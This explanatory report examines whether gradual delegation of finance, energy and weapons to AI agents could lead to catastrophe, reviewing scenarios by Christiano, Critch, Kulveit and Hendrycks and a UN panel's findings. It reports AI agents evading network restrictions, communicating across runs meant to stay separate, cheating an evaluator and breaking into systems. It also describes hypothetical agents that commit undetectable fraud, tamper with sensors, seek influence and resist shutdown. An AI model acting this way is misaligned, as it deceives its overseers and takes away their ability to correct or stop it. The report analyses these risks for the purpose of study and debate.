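# Gradual Handover of Finance, Energy and Weapons to AI Agents: Is It a Realistic Path to Catastrophe?

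## What would handing control to AI agents mean?

Gradual handover is a scenario in which people lose control of important systems without any person or machine seizing it. Banks, grid operators and armed forces let AI run a little more of their work each year because each step saves time or money. Eventually the people formally in charge can no longer overrule the machines, and when the machines fail, they cannot recover. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described well-known scenarios like this. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader version, gradual disempowerment, in which human influence erodes across the economy, culture and the state. This report focuses mostly on finance, energy and weapons because they are critical systems, in which a failure would quickly harm very many people.

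### From advice to acting alone

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), made up of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines an AI agent in its preliminary report as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using whatever tools it has. By this definition, a system that has a login to the accounts and moves money itself over a series of steps is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to move money is not.

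A bank that pays wages and suppliers' invoices and makes transfers to other banks for its business customers might at first use AI only as an adviser. The system reads the queue, marks payments that look fraudulent and suggests an order of release, but a clerk "in the loop" approves each payment. A year later, the system releases payments itself, while two staff members "on the loop" watch a screen and have ten minutes to veto any of them. Later still, the bank removes the veto, leaving staff "out of the loop". The system then releases and holds payments, borrows overnight when the bank runs short of cash, and leaves a summary for staff to read in the morning.

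Delegation means giving a system authority to act without a person approving each action first. In this bank, it starts at the veto stage, where a person can still block a payment, but the payment goes out if nobody objects.

According to reports cited by Hindustan Times, some American banks are limiting their AI agents' access and re-examining their ways of halting one that oversteps its powers. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance under which financial firms would classify their models partly by how autonomous the models are and what actions they can take.

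Ordinary automation differs from handing control to an AI agent, although the two can be hard to tell apart. The bank probably already has a rule that holds any large transfer to a new payee. Nobody approves each hold, so in a loose sense the bank has delegated that decision to the rule. But an employee can read the rule and predict what it will do tomorrow, and when it goes wrong, it does so in the same way every time. An AI agent is given a goal, such as keeping fraud losses low without annoying customers, and chooses how to meet it. It might delay a payment, phone the customer, or write a small program to handle part of the job. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) singles out that last ability, arguing that an agent with complete freedom to write and run its own code could override human control. The paper therefore favours semi-autonomous systems, which leave people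 some control. Software with fixed rules has traded shares and protected power lines for decades, so counting all of it would greatly overstate how far any handover to AI agents has gone.

Agents can also fail in a way that fixed rules do not, as the UN panel explains in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An AI system that is not pursuing a goal may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and more competence usually helps. Misalignment is harder to fix because a capable system's actions work together towards something its users do not want, and better planning can make the behaviour worse. Suppose the bank judges its payment agent by monthly fraud losses, which are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the bank cares about. The agent could improve that number by freezing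 the accounts of honest customers whose business is awkward to check, and a more capable agent would find more of these accounts to freeze.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines what AI agents did during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI between May and July of that year. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

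### Authority on paper, control in practice

Throughout the changes at the bank, the board keeps nominal authority over payments, which is the legal right to decide how they are run. But the bank can lose effective control, which is the practical ability to understand, overrule, stop or replace the system in time, even if its organisation chart stays the same.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. Suppose the agent starts sending suppliers' money to the wrong accounts. Somebody has to notice, but the dashboard shows only the total volume of payments, which looks normal. Somebody has to decide what to do, but the people who used to run the queue by hand left three years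 ago. Somebody has to intervene, but the only switch available stops every payment the bank makes, including wages. The paper also takes from cybernetics the requirement of "requisite variety", which roughly means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Two people who have to check forty thousand payments an hour lack that capacity, even if they have clear authority to do so.

The Indian draft guidance calls for human oversight and for the ability to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch. These measures are sensible, but a bank could install the switch and then find that shutting the model down would do the bank too much harm.

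The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe an arrangement, not how much control a person has. A clerk who approves four thousand payments a day and reads few of them is in the loop but controls very little, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A supervisor on the loop may control much more if the alarms are good and the bank rehearses a manual fallback. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a similar point in its preliminary report: putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The panel would rather assign people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, deep context or ethical judgment. It also finds that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement that specifies when people can intervene and what they can reverse.

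Chin and colleagues also observe that control depends on who is meant to have it and at what level. A bank might lose control of individual payments but keep control of its solvency, while a customer whose wages vanished would say control had been lost. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. The scenario therefore does not require an AI that is superintelligent or that seeks power.

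### The five claims

Spelled out, the scenario is a chain of five claims.

1. Capability: AI agents become good enough to do the work of running critical systems.
2. Delegation: institutions let the agents act without prior approval.
3. Loss of effective control: people lose the practical ability to overrule or replace the agents.
4. Widespread failure: the agents fail, or act against human interests, in many places at once.
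5. Irreparable damage: nobody can repair the harm afterwards.

Sceptics mainly dispute the claims about delegation and loss of effective control. They expect a distrustful public to resist giving AI such authority, and they expect institutions, which have good reasons to be cautious, to grant it slowly and keep the ability to take it back. If an institution does go too far, they expect a visible but survivable failure that scares the others into changing course. Defenders of the scenario reply that competitive pressure would override these restraints. A bank or an army would expect to lose to less cautious rivals if it held back, so it might go ahead even if its own staff had doubts.

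The sceptics' case does not depend on AI progress stalling, because even a very capable agent has no effect on a power grid that nobody has connected it to. A stall would also be hard to defend as an assumption now, since the UN panel's preliminary report includes an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel also lists remaining weaknesses, including reliability, complex multi-step projects and interaction with physical systems. Weakness with physical systems presumably matters more in running a power station than in processing payments.

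The main worry is correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a model, data, a supplier or a trigger. A failure at a single bank is a problem only for that bank and its customers. The panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so institutions that believe they chose independently may have bought very similar systems. The shared fault could be a malfunction rather than misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that even if researchers solved alignment, malfunctions could still cause a disaster once AI systems had enough access and permissions. Their argument is theoretical, and they attach no probability to it.

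Only the worst outcome requires every step in the chain to occur. A payment agent could financially ruin many people in an afternoon even if staff could switch it off at any moment.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

People use "catastrophe" to mean very different things in this debate, so it helps to ask how many people would suffer, how badly, and whether anyone could reverse the outcome.

A recoverable disaster might be a long blackout across several countries, or a collapse of payments that empties shops and bankrupts firms. Many people could die, but the survivors would switch off the agents, rebuild and write new rules. The worst disasters of this kind would, in the words of a US statute, "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Permanent loss of human control differs because people could never again change how the systems they depend on are run, even if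 they lived comfortably. Extinction would also be permanent. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes between these outcomes. It says loss of control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and "perhaps even" permanent human disempowerment. The added caution about permanence is reasonable, because evidence that agents could black out a continent supports a claim of disaster much more than a claim that nobody would ever get the grid back.

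"Loss of control" has the same ambiguity. The UN panel defined it in the September brief. The press release for that brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says control is lost when people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This definition sets no minimum for the harm and does not require the situation to last, so it matches the third claim in the chain but does not settle the fifth. The panel does not predict severe loss of control or give a probability or date for it, but it also declines to treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

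Other official definitions differ on this point. In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Stix and colleagues report, loss of control means people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the UN wording. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, the EU definition covers events that have already happened. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator was asked only to find the cheapest option but bought it, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. That falls far short of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, as Hindustan Times quotes him, that significant loss-of-control events are already happening and could easily occur in financial markets, he must mean something closer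 to the EU and UN definitions.

Stix and colleagues tried to work out what researchers mean by loss of control from the scenarios they publish. They reviewed 130 works and kept each passage that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome and that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, only 12 of which described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the cost of the damage.

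The team then sorted events into three degrees. A "Deviation" does limited harm that people can easily contain, as with the unwanted purchase. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and human extinction is the main example. The team drew the line between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion, adjusted for inflation, a threshold US agencies had used to identify national-level events.

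None of the 12 concrete scenarios fell below that line; the cheapest came to about $30 billion. Eight were Bounded and four were Strict, and all four Strict scenarios were extinctions. Half of the Bounded scenarios involve failing infrastructure, economic disruption or war, the areas that finance, energy and weapons cover. In one Bounded scenario, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.

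Most published scenarios are therefore severe but survivable. This shows what the literature is about, but it is weak evidence of what is likely, because it rests on only twelve scenarios that researchers wrote down. Stix and colleagues note that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have helped the four extinction scenarios pass the filter.

A bigger difficulty for gradual handover is that the study leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain to assess. It also uses a single dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so an outcome that does little damage in any given year but never ends would be hard to place on its chart. Yet that may be the most characteristic result of a slow handover, with electricity still running and wages still paid but nobody able to change how any of it works. Stix and colleagues do acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem",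 in which it is difficult to say when control was lost. At the bank, it might have been the day the veto ended or the day the last clerk who knew the manual process retired, and neither event would have set off an alarm.

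## How could delegation end in catastrophe?

Several writers have described how a slow handover might go wrong, and they disagree about the cause. In some accounts, the AI agents pursue the wrong goal. In another, they do exactly what their owners want, and the damage comes from how they react to one another. Training each agent to do what its owner wants would therefore prevent some of these disasters but not others.

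### Getting what you measure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented. An investor can look up her wealth on paper but may not know how much control she has over how the money is used. Anyone can pursue an easily measured goal by trying many strategies and keeping those that improve the number. Machine learning does this on an enormous scale, so it improves our ability to hit measurable targets faster than our ability to get what those targets stand for.

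As institutions hand over more decisions to AI agents, their proxy objectives diverge from what people want. Company profits at first reflect value to customers, but eventually companies make most of their money by manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Police forces drive down complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain. Advisers persuade investors who want to do some good with their profits that they have done so, whether or not they have.

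People can fix these problems for a while. The bank with the payment agent could add a penalty for every honest customer whose account the agent freezes, and that would probably help. But Christiano expects the systems to become too complicated for people to work out the next fix. People would then have to hand that job to AI too, and judge the results by another number. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for a time, and the damage would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some governments might slow the handover, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

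One commenter on the post expected people to solve this problem by default, because they could use better AI to improve their own reasoning too. That might work if people can tell good advice from advice that merely persuades them, but it is easier to measure whether advice is persuasive than whether it is good.

### An economy that nobody understands

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) follows the same problem through investment, factories and war. He posted it shortly after Andrew Critch published a similar story about automated companies. "Outer" alignment concerns the objective that developers train a system to pursue. In this story, the systems learn their objective properly, but pursuing it leads to disaster.

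The story begins with a boom in which AI runs factories, warehouses and building sites. Automated investors choose which companies to fund using forecasts and audits that AI also produces. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and the US defence department uses it to help decide what to buy. Everyone expects automated systems to manage the drones in a fast conflict because people could not keep up. The boom still makes sense to people at this stage, and American defence officials mostly worry about falling behind China.

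Then people can no longer check the details. Nobody can say why one robot design is better than another, and the case for an investment rests on strange predictions about the economy six months ahead. So people start to judge by results. Their account balances go up, customers like the products, and American cities survive the war games.

Some of those results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the returns look excellent until the client tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because corrupted messages from the city still make everything look fine.

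These problems are easy to fix. Developers penalise the adviser whenever anyone discovers a fraud, however late. They score factories on corrected accounts and check on the city by satellite. They then audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices, and add a hundred more cameras in case someone tampers with one. The systems learn to keep anything from looking suspicious next year as well as now.

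An adviser can avoid the penalty for fraud either by staying honest or by committing fraud that nobody will ever discover. Honesty is the safer choice as long as people can investigate properly. But as the economy grows stranger, undetectable fraud becomes easier, and nothing in the training discourages it.

Meanwhile, people keep their nominal authority but lose effective control. Chief executives can talk as if they understand their companies only because AI gives them their talking points. Even the people in charge of the army cannot understand it. For some time, people could still shut everything down and let experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. Life is also going well, with beautiful new homes and great products, so it is hard to point to any harm.

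Drones then become a threat inside cities, because they can steal, kidnap and extort, and nobody can tell who sent them. Every city needs automated defences. New regulations eventually make attacks traceable, and people are safe, although they do not understand the regulations or the surveillance that supports them. Governments also sign treaties, but their only evidence that the treaties work is that nobody is dying.

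For a time, watchdogs warn of real dangers and people act on the warnings. Eventually nobody can tell true warnings from false ones. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

The catastrophe comes when the systems for detecting problems fail and no report shows it. Machines disable sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Earlier precautions had prevented every disaster that the forecasts could show, but this one did not appear because the forecasts only predicted what the sensors would record.

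In Christiano's story, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. Multiplying the three figures would not give the story's probability, because the outcome depends partly on how hard alignment is and how well society handles AI. He doubts that society would be so competent and unified, and thinks it more likely that AI would be committing fraud and theft everywhere much earlier while people yell at each other.

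His story takes roughly three years to go from a slightly strange world to runaway technological change. He guessed that this would really take between 3 and 30 years, and he thought a much slower pace would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He leaves out the large amount of alignment research that people and their AI assistants would be doing during that time, although he sees a reasonable chance that it would fail. This is a big omission, because AI that can run a whole economy could presumably do a lot of alignment research.

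### Systems that seek influence

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, some AI systems pursue influence for themselves. Developers train AI by searching through many patterns of behaviour and keeping the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well, because performing well gets it more responsibility. Such an agent at the bank might process payments for years without a mistake.

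Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. It might happen often, because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it less likely, though possible, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

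Screening for such agents could backfire. If the bank gives more authority to agents that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain authority. Once the agents can outthink human inspectors, the bank needs AI inspectors, and training those inspectors may produce influence-seekers too.

Early failures would be scattered, such as an automated company that steals money and disappears. Large-scale trouble begins only when people depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover from a correlated failure. Until then, an influence-seeking system does best by cooperating, but after that point it may do better by securing its position for the aftermath of such a failure.

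Christiano expects the trigger to be an outside shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few AI systems react badly and make the shock worse. More systems then face conditions unlike anything in their training, and frightened people make mistakes too. The destruction might look like any other breakdown of a complicated system, but the influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them.

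It is unclear whether so many systems would turn at once. One commenter on the post argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Humanity might be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make it likely. Another commenter replied that such a failure would not need especially strong coordination, citing China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords. The first commenter then suggested that the likelihood depends on how powerful each system is. Coordinating a catastrophe against the opposition of other systems seems difficult for systems as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. If so, thousands of separate payment agents would be less worrying than a few systems that each ran an army.

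### Who controls the weapons?

Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that Christiano's wording hid the role of armed force and could leave readers thinking that no robot armies seize control. A Vox article had described the post roughly that way, treating "influence" as skill at persuading people. Shulman argued that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that even a united humanity could not overcome.

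Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of the second part and that he had understated the destruction. But he expected failure to come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing such a war. For example, military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing happens. They would probably panic and respond strongly, but that response might fail in the same way. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that readers should understand this. Another commenter thought AI might take over mostly by persuasion and would not need an army.

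Discussing the first part of the post, Christiano thought robot armies were not a short-term concern. He thought developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, and that the decisive failure would come before a robot takeover, when people could no longer understand what was happening. He expected the takeover to follow perhaps about a year later. His median expectation, though, was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

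Weapons therefore differ from other critical systems, because armed machines could stop engineers from switching the agents off. After a collapse of payments or a long blackout, engineers can still walk into the building and shut the agents down.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people in order to function. This need protects people even when nobody planned it. For example, a government that relies on income tax and needs citizens to staff its offices and fight its wars cannot ignore them completely. If it could get its revenue from automated companies and fight its wars with machines, it would have less reason to care what happened to its citizens.

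In the economy, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace workers and the people who decide where money goes. In culture, they expect AI to produce more and more of what people read and watch. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) criticises much of their argument but praises their point that cultures have always had to keep their members economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint disappears once nobody needs human labour. In the state, they expect AI to write legislation, explain what the law is and put it into practice, so officials make fewer real decisions.

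When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in others. People without wages have less money to spend on political campaigns or on films and newspapers that take their side. If cultural attitudes shift toward seeing human decisions as inefficient, voters may stop objecting when officials hand over more of them to AI. A government that does not depend on its citizens is less likely to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

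### A cascade without misalignment

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a late 2025 column on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, opens with a fictional disaster in July 2028. It starts with a minor bug at a company that manages traffic for many of the world's biggest internet services. Those services use AI agents to rent servers elsewhere when their main supplier fails, and the agents all do so at once. Agents at the other cloud firms mistake the flood of requests for a possible cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow down existing ones.

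Companies with their own servers switch to them, and electricity demand jumps. AI agents at power utilities respond with rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars lose their connection and pull over, blocking ambulances and fire engines. Large financial institutions have procedures to avoid trouble, but millions of ordinary investors have told their trading agents to exploit unusual market movements, and share prices swing wildly. Hundreds of people die, and stock markets lose trillions of dollars.

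Every agent in this story does what its owner wants, so aligning each agent better with its owner would not have helped. The columnist suggests that developers test how different models behave together and publish the results. A universal identity system for agents might also make it easier to see which agent did what.

The columnist admits that experts could quibble with the details. For instance, the blackouts would happen only if utilities had let AI agents cut off customers. But the scenario is useful because it shows how a fault could spread from computing to electricity and finance without any agent seeking power.

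This disaster also ends, because the authorities temporarily close all markets and IT teams restore some order after days of chaos. People still have enough effective control to repair the damage. The cascade would become permanent only if something stopped them, such as a shortage of people who knew how to restart the systems without AI, or agents that resisted being switched off.

### The versions side by side

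The table lists the stories by mechanism. The two parts of Christiano's 2019 post have separate rows, and his 2021 story is listed as the automated economy.

| Version | What fails | Is misalignment necessary? | Is the end sudden? | What makes it irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting what you measure | Proxy objectives come apart from what people want | Yes | No | People cannot understand the systems well enough to correct them |
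| Automated economy | Sensors and audits stop showing the truth | Yes | Yes, after a long period of apparent success | Machines control the sensors and use force against people who intervene |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many systems stop cooperating during a crisis | Yes | Usually | The systems survive the crisis and people cannot remove them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop serving people they no longer need | Disputed | No | People lose the economic, cultural and political influence they would need to recover |
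| Agent cascade | Agents react badly to one another | No | Yes | Nothing, because people restore order |

### Are the steps clear enough?

Ozzie Gooen, another researcher, found both Christiano's 2019 post and the gradual disempowerment paper vague and speculative. He saw no clear steps from a world with many capable AI systems to one that people cannot control, and no clear model of what determines the outcome. He argued that in many possible futures, AI would manage complexity and coordination better than people do, and life would improve. Inequality might grow, but humanity as a whole would not necessarily lose control. He wanted something measurable, such as a test of how wisely commonly used AI systems reason, and evidence that the score affects how well society does.

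The request for a measurable factor is fair, and none of these stories contains one. But Christiano's 2021 story gives a fairly complete sequence of steps, and it is consistent with Gooen's view of complexity. In it, machines run the economy extremely well by every measure people have, but things go wrong because people cannot check whether those measures still mean anything.

Gooen suggested that an AI system should forecast the results of a broad instruction before carrying it out, so that people would see problems early. This would catch many foolish instructions, but the people in Christiano's story already have excellent forecasts of everything their sensors will record. Safety therefore also depends on whether AI systems will tell people the truth about things people cannot verify. Gooen's optimism depends on something similar, since he expected things to go well if AI systems reasoned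 without serious gaps and people could generally align or control them.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has a different objection to the gradual disempowerment paper, and to a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that every feedback loop in both makes the danger worse, and that neither includes loops in which people notice the danger and slow it down. He thinks real societies would argue about AI, form movements for and against it, and perhaps come into serious conflict before the technology had advanced very far. The mere expectation that it would advance might be enough to cause this, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail.

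This criticism fits Christiano's stories less well. His 2019 post includes popular pressure for reform and governments that try to slow down, and his 2021 story has many regulations and treaties. The reforms in those stories are badly aimed, cost too much, or rest on measurements that later fail. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but he uses history mainly to illustrate patterns and does not show that the resistance would succeed. He also says that events could branch, reverse or change abruptly. This makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely and leaves room for the early chaos that Christiano thought more realistic than his own story.

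### Does the story need misalignment?

Davidson spent a couple of days on the gradual disempowerment paper and describes his notes as very rough. His main objection is that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misalignment or end with a few people holding most of the power. He accepts that all humans could lose power even after researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, but guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

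He starts with the economy. If AI replaces workers, wages disappear, but by default people still own the companies and the machines. They could have AI invest their money. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with money could also keep choosing what to read and watch. If AI-made culture harmed some of them, they would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

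As for the state, Davidson says that only dozens of people control the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power. He finds it hard to see why so few people, with so much at stake, would fail to agree on a way to prevent it.

If Davidson is right, most people could still end up powerless. But some humans would keep effective control, so the chain of five claims would fail at the third. Everyone else would need a way to restrain those few people, which is a different problem from taking control back from machines.

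Davidson also doubts that AI could stay only slightly misaligned for long. The distinctive version of gradual disempowerment requires systems that neglect human interests without actively seeking power, but people would set millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were honest enough to help, each improvement would make the next easier. Systems that secretly sabotaged the work would pose the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Shulman had made much the same argument about Christiano's 2019 post. Davidson allows for a middle case in which the systems neither help much nor interfere.

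Davidson then tried to build the most convincing version he could. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. People come to think it is fine for AI to pursue its own preferences some of the time, and they prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks. Those who object use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. It is the kind of concrete sequence Gooen wanted, although it still depends on AI that is somewhat misaligned.

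Kulveit replied that the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If it means AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen without misalignment and without a few people taking power. If it means AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he accepts Davidson's point.

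He also answered the arguments about money, culture and government. Owning shares protects people only while the state enforces property rights. Institutions can collect income in people's name and give them little say over it, much as Britain collects taxes in the King's name. Consumers cannot simply steer culture with their spending, because culture shapes what they want to buy. A government's AI systems would probably serve the institution, with the officials at the top merely approving what the systems propose. If the systems instead served a president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens would fight.

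Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the AI systems' goals, and why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. These are good questions, and Kulveit's side answered them only in part. One of his co-authors pointed out that political leaders regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers, so access to good AI advice may not be enough.

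Two of the co-authors, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, took part in the discussion. One participant replied that share ownership may protect fewer people than Davidson assumes. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Losing savings would also be much worse in a world without wages, because people could not go back to work. Another participant objected that the law would restrict AI investors at least as much as human ones, so AIs would gain no advantage over people with AI assistance. Davidson thought the restriction would mostly favour the people legally allowed to invest, which would again concentrate power among a few humans.

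Another reply was that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they would be rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI systems would do as they please afterwards. Anyone who refused might fall behind those who accepted. The same co-author expected safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition could stop people from using a solution to alignment even if they had one. Davidson agreed that competitive pressure to hand control to misaligned AI was a real danger, but he thought such pressure described the problem better than a loop between the economy, culture and the state.

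## Does competition force institutions to delegate?

Suppose the bank with the payment agent had kept its clerks, who take four hours to approve a large transfer, while a rival let its own agent approve the same transfer in ten seconds. Some business customers would move to the faster bank. The cautious bank would then have to drop its clerks to compete, or accept that it would shrink. Defenders of the scenario expect most institutions to face this choice eventually, and they think those that keep slow human approval will lose to their faster rivals. If they are right, caution would offer only temporary protection, because cautious people would run a shrinking share of the banks.

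This argument supports the claim about delegation, but showing that the agents would go on to cause harm requires a separate argument.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software that analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry. The most automated companies close deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities, until they need nothing from companies outside this network, which Critch calls the production web. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

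People find it hard to object because goods are plentiful and cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, so auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because courts look for harm to consumers, and prices are low. By the time people agree that the companies threaten their survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

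Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies are doing. But some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen theirs too or lose their importance.

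Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. On this view, fixing or stopping one company would achieve little, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself. He says researchers still need to work out how much pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

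Competition explains why these companies automate, but not why they stop serving their owners. A fully automated company whose AI worked for its shareholders could join the same network and produce goods just as cheaply, and it would have no reason to use up the air its shareholders breathe. Critch's companies go wrong because training shaped their objectives around productive business practices, and nobody can tell what those objectives are. The story therefore needs a reason why companies whose AI serves their shareholders would lose to the others.

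### Which agents would spread?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that if AI agents are highly skilled, companies and countries that resist delegating to them will lose to those that don't. He expects companies to check their agents' work carefully at first, then remove the checks "in the name of efficiency" after months or years in which nobody needs to correct anything. He also expects instructions to become vaguer, since telling an agent to plan a new advertising campaign takes less effort than describing one. An agent with a vague task needs wider powers, such as access to bank accounts and the authority to hire and fire.

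He then applies evolutionary theory, using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet these conditions without DNA. Companies will give agents different goals and limits, developers will build new agents from old ones, and customers will copy whatever works.

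Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. He thinks the second would generally do better, because it can do everything the first can and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. Its owner would then grow, and competitors would copy the agent. He calls such agents "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, adds the example of AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand.

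Lewontin's conditions imply that some agents will spread faster than others, but they don't determine which ones. Farmers, for example, bred docile cattle by keeping the docile animals. Similarly, law-abiding agents would spread if regulators caught enough lawbreaking agents and fined their owners heavily enough. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented coordination could prevent these competitive struggles, but he also observes that a product can spread just by appearing useful. Buyers can only select for what they can see, which is the same problem that proxy objectives have.

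His argument is in some tension with the worry about correlated failure, because he expects many different agents and notes that variety limits cascading errors. The two ideas are compatible if companies build on the same few models but give them different goals and limits.

### Will a human stay in the loop?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become part of many critical systems, including military ones, "within a small number of years". He thought a country that refused to adopt it would be completely dominated by its adversaries. He recalled that people once said they would never connect AI to the internet, and he expected them to break the promise to keep a human in the loop too.

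Aschenbrenner calls himself a strong optimist about solving alignment and has argued against an AI pause, so general pessimism about AI does not explain the prediction. But he supports it with only that one precedent and the threat from adversaries. He also had a financial interest in his thesis. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on it. Dubach reviewed his forecasts in 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The prediction about human approval depends on what governments and armies decide, so it seems closer to the less convincing political forecasts.

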